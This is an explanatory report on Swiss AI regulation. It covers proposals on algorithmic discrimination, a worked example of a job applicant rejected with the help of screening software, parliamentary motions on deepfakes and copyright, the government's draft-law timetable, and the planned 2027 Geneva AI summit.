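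They rejected a general AI law because few of these problems are unique to software. People also discriminate, and advertisers manipulated customers long before algorithms existed. They wanted a mix of general and sector-specific rules, mostly through selective changes to existing laws. They thought existing data protection law could in principle handle the privacy questions, but that the first four problems needed new rules.

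Some of their suggestions were modest. They opposed strict liability for everyone who operates such software, preferring to examine it sector by sector, and wanted to update the Product Liability Act to clearly cover software. They suggested that consumers might get a right to withdraw from purchases made under manipulation. They also wanted the government to examine bans or moratoria on facial recognition in public places, where it could lead to mass surveillance, and on social scoring that controls access to basic resources.

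Their most far-reaching idea was a general equal treatment law that would apply to companies and cover discrimination by both people and machines. Once someone presented initial evidence of discrimination, the company would have to show that its decision did not depend on a protected characteristic such as age or origin.

Little academic debate appears to have followed the government's decision. In a 2026 article for the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), Lara Burkhalter weighs easier access to the EU market against more regulation, much as the 2025 overview did. A limited search found no academic lawyer who had argued since the decision for adopting the AI Act in full.

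Gabriel Meier, a practising rather than academic lawyer at the firm MLL Legal, told Swissinfo that Switzerland should adopt a cross-sectoral framework closely aligned with the EU's AI Act, because Swiss companies in the EU market must comply with it anyway. This argument is good for exporters but weaker for firms with only Swiss customers.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a private Swiss employer uses software to sort applications, and a 56-year-old woman receives a rejection. She suspects that her age or her sex counted against her.

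Today, a job applicant has the right to know about an automated decision only if it was fully automated. She could then also state her view, ask for a human to review the decision and request information about its logic. She has none of these rights if a recruiter merely used the software's score, an example from the Federal Office of Justice's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), background material for a workshop on the Council of Europe's AI convention. She could still ask what personal data the employer held about her, but she might not know that there was a score to ask about.

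Her legal claims depend on the kind of discrimination. The Gender Equality Act forbids private employers from rejecting her because she is a woman. She could demand written reasons and compensation of up to three months' pay, but not the job itself. The Act makes discrimination easier to prove in matters such as pay and dismissal, but not in hiring.

Swiss law has no general ban on discrimination between private parties, so to challenge age discrimination she would have to rely mainly on the personal rights that economiesuisse cites. In some cases these rights allow a victim to demand compensation or an end to the discrimination, but the outcome would be uncertain.

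Data protection law may also have required the employer to assess the software's risks. But the law doesn't directly penalise a firm that skips this assessment, and the assessment need not cover discrimination by a private company. The data protection commissioner can order an assessment and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs, but only after learning of the case.

The proposals would change her position in different ways:

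| | What she could learn | What she could contest or claim |
|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch CH | Rights to information and reasons, though the paper spells these out mainly for public authorities | Discrimination by a private employer, with a lighter burden of proof and the option of suing as a group |
| Digital Society Switzerland | That the employer used software, for what purpose, and with which data and criteria | Breaches of the employer's duties, through the authority or the courts |
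| Digital Society Initiative | The data and criteria behind the decision | Discrimination by a private employer, who would have to rebut her initial evidence |
| economiesuisse | What current law provides, plus anything employers disclose voluntarily | What current law provides, unless courts or Parliament close a particular gap |

Digital Society Switzerland's proposal would give her the most information, but not necessarily a claim for age discrimination. The employer would have to prove that it had classified and documented its software properly, which it could do even if the software disadvantaged older people. The academics' equal treatment law would address that disadvantage directly. The two proposals would work better together, because a right to sue would be of little use to her if she never learned that software was involved.

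Proving the case could remain difficult. The Digital Society Initiative expected this to be easier with software than with human recruiters, because one can generally identify the criteria a program used. Four years later, the Federal Office of Justice warned that opaque systems make it very hard to determine why someone was rejected. Even if an employer deletes the age field, software could infer age from the year of a degree. However, an expert with access to the system could submit the same application many times with different ages and compare the results, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. The access powers that Digital Society Switzerland wants for its authority would allow such tests.

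### Is existing law enough?

The example only partly supports economiesuisse's reliance on existing law. That law works reasonably well when the software decides alone and discriminates by sex, but badly when a recruiter approves the result and the discrimination is by age.

The gap on age is not specific to AI, since a human recruiter who prefers younger candidates is just as hard to sue. The Zurich academics said much the same and concluded that Switzerland needs a law against discrimination by anyone, whereas economiesuisse worries about the freedom to choose one's contractual partners. A general equality law would also burden employers who don't use AI, because they might have to document their reasons for every rejection.

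Software makes the gap more serious because many employers can buy the same product and reject the same people, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects applicants to one company. The Federal Office of Justice warned that discrimination could become systemic in this way. Parliament could ratify the AI Convention without passing a general equality law, because the convention creates no new fundamental rights and only requires protection to be as effective with AI as without it.

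The gap in information, which arises from automation itself, is easier to close. Deleting one word from the Data Protection Act would largely close it. The duty to inform would still apply only to decisions with legal consequences or a significant effect on someone, so employers would not have to send notices about routine uses of software such as spreadsheets. Economiesuisse says it can accept selective amendments of this kind. Voluntary declarations by employers could achieve something similar, but they would help an applicant only if her employer had signed one, and she probably could not enforce it in court.

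## What has Parliament asked for, and what has changed since the decision?

Members of Parliament have asked for binding rules on particular problems, such as deepfakes, discrimination by algorithms and AI companies' use of copyrighted work. A limited search found no motion demanding a general AI law. The government is still preparing its own draft and now plans to start the consultation in spring 2027. Some members have also begun to press for international rules on the most powerful AI models.

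### Calls for rules and calls for restraint

Parliament has two chambers, the National Council with 200 members and the Council of States with 46. A motion needs the approval of both chambers, but a postulate needs only one. Six proposals show the range of demands. They come from members of the FDP (the centre-right Liberals), the Greens, the Green Liberals and the Social Democrats (SP).

| Author | Demand | Federal Council's position | Outcome |
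|---|---|---|---|
| Marcel Dobler (FDP), postulate, 2023 | Look for gaps and uncertainties in the law on AI | Existing federal bodies would do the analysis | No vote found |
| Raphaël Mahaim (Greens), motion, 2023 | Rules on deepfakes in the public sphere | Against | National Council rejected it in May 2025 |
| Balthasar Glättli (Greens), motion, 2024 | Protection against discrimination by AI and algorithms | Against | On the agenda in summer 2026, no vote found |
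| Petra Gössi (FDP), motion, 2024 | Protection for copyrighted works that AI providers use | In favour | Parliament adopted a softened version |
| Katja Christ (Green Liberals), postulate, 2025 | More trustworthy AI through better data | In favour | Adopted in spring 2026 |
| Linda de Ventura (SP), motion, 2026 | A binding international treaty on severe AI risks | Against, but partly shares the aim | No vote found |

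Dobler submitted his postulate less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. According to slides from the Bern Academy of the Arts (HKB), he asked where the law had gaps and whether current legal practice was enough to address the public's uncertainty. He also asked whether experts from business, science and campaign groups should draw up a strategy, and whether the government needed a timetable for legislation. Dobler was vice-president of digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digitalisation, and wanted to encourage innovation as well as settle legal doubts. The government's later review of the options addressed many of the same questions.

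According to datenrecht.ch, the Federal Council replied that existing federal bodies would carry out the analysis. It gave a similar answer to another of Christ's proposals, a motion for a national AI strategy and a national competence centre. datenrecht.ch's *Motion Christ (25.3288)* summarises the answer as support for the aims but not for additional bodies. This is weak evidence that the draft law will leave supervision to existing authorities rather than create the new one that Digital Society Switzerland wants.

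The government's response to Mahaim's motion shows how it has used its own preparations as a reason to wait. In 2023 the Federal Council argued that Parliament should wait for the official analysis of AI regulation, and that even abroad only the draft EU AI Act had a specific rule on deepfakes. The analysis was complete by the time the National Council voted on 6 May 2025. According to datenrecht.ch, the government then pointed to the coming consultation draft, to which Parliament could propose additions on deepfakes.

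Glättli submitted a second motion, calling for transparent, risk-based impact assessments when the federal government itself uses AI. The National Council's *Ergänzung zur Tagesordnung* (2025), a supplement to its agenda, records that the Federal Council opposed it. Marionna Schlatter, also of the Greens, has taken over his motion on discrimination, which was still on Parliament's agenda two years after he submitted it. The government plans to include both subjects in its own draft, so its opposition to the motions doesn't necessarily mean it rejects their aims.

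The FDP's motion *Pilotprogramm KI-Assistenz in Asylverfahren* (2025) would require the migration and border authorities to start testing AI assistants in parts of the asylum process within 12 months. The party argued that the software could do routine work without replacing the legal examination of a case, and that data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky data processing. Digital Society Switzerland would ban automated asylum decisions, including systems that support a human decision. Whether such a ban would cover the pilot would depend on whether the assistants sort documents or recommend outcomes.

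The Social Democrats' general position comes closest to a call for broad regulation. In a position paper, the SP (2024) called democratic control and regulation of AI urgent. It argued that choosing what data to feed these systems is a political decision that a few unaccountable companies should not make.

Christ's postulate on data met less resistance from the government, though Erich Hess of the right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed it, according to the Swiss Parliament (2026). The industry association Swico supported it on condition that the government respect free-market principles. In 2026, Andrea Gmür-Schönenberger of the Centre party submitted a motion to protect children on large platforms and search engines. According to Swico (2026), it would require providers to analyse the risks of their products regularly, and similar safeguards would apply to generative AI.

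### The copyright motion

Gössi's motion is the clearest case of Parliament demanding new rules for AI companies. It began as a demand for strict rules but became much vaguer on its way through both chambers. *Besserer Schutz des geistigen Eigentums vor KI-Missbrauch* (2025), a report by the Council of States' committee for science, education and culture (WBK-S), sets out the texts and the arguments.

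Gössi argued that AI services exploit Swiss journalism in two ways. Developers train language models on articles without permission. Services such as Perplexity then fetch new articles, sometimes from behind a paywall, and give users a reworded version, so the users have less reason to visit the newspaper. She wanted the Copyright Act to make three things clear:

1. Providers of generative AI need the consent of the rights holders to read, process and offer such content.
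2. They cannot rely on exceptions in copyright law, such as those for private use or scientific research.
3. Swiss law applies, and Swiss courts can hear the case, whenever a service offers the content in Switzerland.

The Federal Council recommended adoption on 19 February 2025, a week after deciding against a general AI law, and the Council of States adopted the motion in March. The National Council agreed there was a problem, but thought the wording would amount to a ban in practice and harm research and competitiveness. In September it deleted all three points and adopted the rest by 121 votes to 66, with 8 abstentions. The new text still requires comprehensive protection, but adds that Switzerland must not be put at a disadvantage in AI research, development or commercialisation. The committee of the Council of States backed this version by 13 votes to 0, partly because it left the government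 more room, and Parliament has since adopted it.

The two demands are hard to reconcile, because comprehensive protection puts Swiss developers at a disadvantage if they need permission to train on an article and their foreign competitors do not. The original motion would have settled that conflict in favour of authors and publishers, but the amended one leaves the government to decide.

The National Council also raised a more basic difficulty, which is that copyright protects the form of an article but not the information in it, and AI systems mostly need the information. A chatbot's answer may therefore not infringe copyright if it reports a newspaper's discovery in entirely new words, even if the AI company unlawfully copied the article to produce that answer.

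Swico opposed the motion and preferred the amended version only if Parliament insisted on acting. Swico (2025) took the 66 votes against as confirmation that there was no urgent need to legislate. The count alone can't show this, because some members may have voted against the amended text because they found it too weak. Before the motion returned to the Council of States, Swico (2025) cited estimates of AI's economic potential, including the one from its white paper with PwC. These estimates do not show what stricter copyright would cost.

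The Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property is now drafting changes to the Copyright Act, separately from the draft on the AI Convention. The Federal Chancellery's *FAQ KI und Urheberrecht* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for starting the consultation. Parliament has also sent back a bill that would make large online services such as Google pay for journalistic content, so that the government can examine how the bill should apply to AI. Combining the two projects may give publishers broader rights, but Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025), updated in June 2026, reports that it will probably delay the payments by about two years.

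### The workshop on the draft law

On 27 October 2025 the Federal Office of Justice invited about 60 people from politics, public administration, business, science and civil society to discuss how Switzerland should implement the AI Convention. They worked in groups on nine subjects, including impact assessments, discrimination, automated decisions, supervision and possible bans. The office's *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025) records the discussion.

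Most participants favoured measured rules that build on existing law and strengthen transparency, fairness, traceability and responsibility. The report does not claim that their views are representative or would win a majority, and such general principles leave a lot of room for disagreement. It identifies three main conflicts:

- **The EU or a Swiss solution:** some wanted compatibility with international rules, especially the EU's, while others wanted an independent approach that relies more on principles and self-regulation.
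- **Uniform or flexible rules:** common minimum standards would treat everyone alike, but a hospital and a bank may need different ones.
- **Certainty or freedom to experiment:** clear rules protect people against abuse and tell firms what is legal, but they can also restrict what firms and researchers try.

The Office's own answers to common questions, also in the report, are more informative about the likely law. The Office had not yet decided between a special AI law and changes to existing laws, and considered the content more important than the form. It said the rules would mainly concern the public sector and should be more flexible for private actors. This is close to the minimal version of the Convention described in the 2025 overview. It would probably disappoint AlgorithmWatch CH, which wants much broader protection against discrimination by private actors.

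The Convention does not cover sustainability or digital sovereignty (control over one's own digital infrastructure and data), so both are outside the Office's mandate. AlgorithmWatch CH would therefore have to pursue its demands on environmental impact through other laws.

The Office also expected the Swiss rules to overlap with the EU AI Act in areas such as impact assessments. If the Swiss rules require similar information, a company could reuse much of its work for both, but manufacturers would still need the second product assessment in the EU.

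### The interim report of October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim report on the work. According to the Federal Office of Communications, the draft will contain rules on risk assessment as well as the four subjects in the original mandate: transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The Federal Office of Justice had made risk assessment a priority a year earlier.

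The announcement does not specify what a company would have to disclose, who would supervise it or whether it could be penalised. The list also omits bans, which were one of the nine subjects at the workshop. The announcement is only a short summary, so bans could still follow, but it gives campaigners little reason to expect them.

The voluntary measures are further along, and two documents have already been published. One surveys what federal agencies are doing or planning on AI in fields such as transport, energy, health and media. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), it should show where authorities work with AI and where there are risks. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own code of conduct. It offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for drawing up the commitments.

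Rösti has also chaired an advisory board meeting at which the media and energy industries presented ideas for regulating themselves. According to the Federal Council, he called transparency and traceability key to public confidence. The guide makes it cheaper for a small firm to adopt a code, but it can still choose the least demanding level or no code at all.

The government originally planned to open the consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. The October announcement gives no reason for the move to spring 2027, and a limited search found none elsewhere. The delay is modest, since the Federal Office of Justice had already given "late 2026 or early 2027" as the likely start after the 2025 workshop. It gave that range because other federal agencies must comment on the draft and the Federal Council must approve it before publication.

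After the consultation, the Office will publish and evaluate the responses and revise the draft. The Federal Council will then submit a bill to Parliament. The government will set the date the law takes effect only after Parliament has finished its work.

### The Geneva summit and severe risks

Until 2026 the Swiss debate was mostly about discrimination, data protection and economic growth. The prospect of an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 drew more attention to severe risks from the most powerful models. The Federal Council announced the plan in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), and President Guy Parmelin confirmed it in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

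The Department of Foreign Affairs (EDA) describes the history of AI summits in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a discussion paper for the Federal Council. The British government held the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to draw attention to the security risks of rapidly developing AI. A smaller summit followed in Seoul, but the one in Paris in February 2025 no longer focused on risks. As host, Switzerland could influence whether the Geneva summit focuses on them again.

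Severe risks also need a different kind of rule from the ones in the planned draft. A Swiss authority can investigate a Swiss employer whose software discriminates against applicants, but the companies that build the most powerful models are based abroad. A dangerous model could cause harm in Switzerland even if no Swiss organisation used it. This is a good reason to seek international rules, though it doesn't settle how strict they should be.

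Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that Rösti, speaking in Geneva on 8 July 2026, said international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal". *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026), a German news report on the same speech, describes his aim as international regulation within the leanest possible framework.

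By October, National Council members from all parliamentary groups were demanding that the summit focus on global AI risks, according to *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026). They wanted Switzerland to take the lead in working towards minimum standards for the risks of the most powerful models. The concern therefore crosses party lines, though a majority of Parliament may not share it. The demand is also compatible with some meanings of "minimal", because a treaty could set strict requirements for a handful of companies and still leave ordinary software alone.

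In the same weeks, just under 30 of the 246 members of Parliament formed a parliamentary group on AI, with Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party as president. The group wants to learn from specialists and see AI in practical use before Parliament decides on rules, and it planned its first event for the winter session of 2026. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) lists the group's supporting organisations as the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users. Many members probably need to know more about the technology, but Salesforce sells AI products and has an interest in the rules. The group's usefulness will depend partly on whether it also hears from critics and independent researchers.

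De Ventura's motion, signed by 14 others, asked the Federal Council to use the summit to start negotiations on a treaty to control severe risks from especially powerful AI, one that would be as ambitious as possible and binding under international law. By 13 November the Federal Council had come out against the motion, although Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government partly shares its aim. Given Rösti's speech, the government may want some international rules but object to a binding treaty, though this is an inference. The National Council can still adopt the motion despite the government's opposition and send it to the Council of States.
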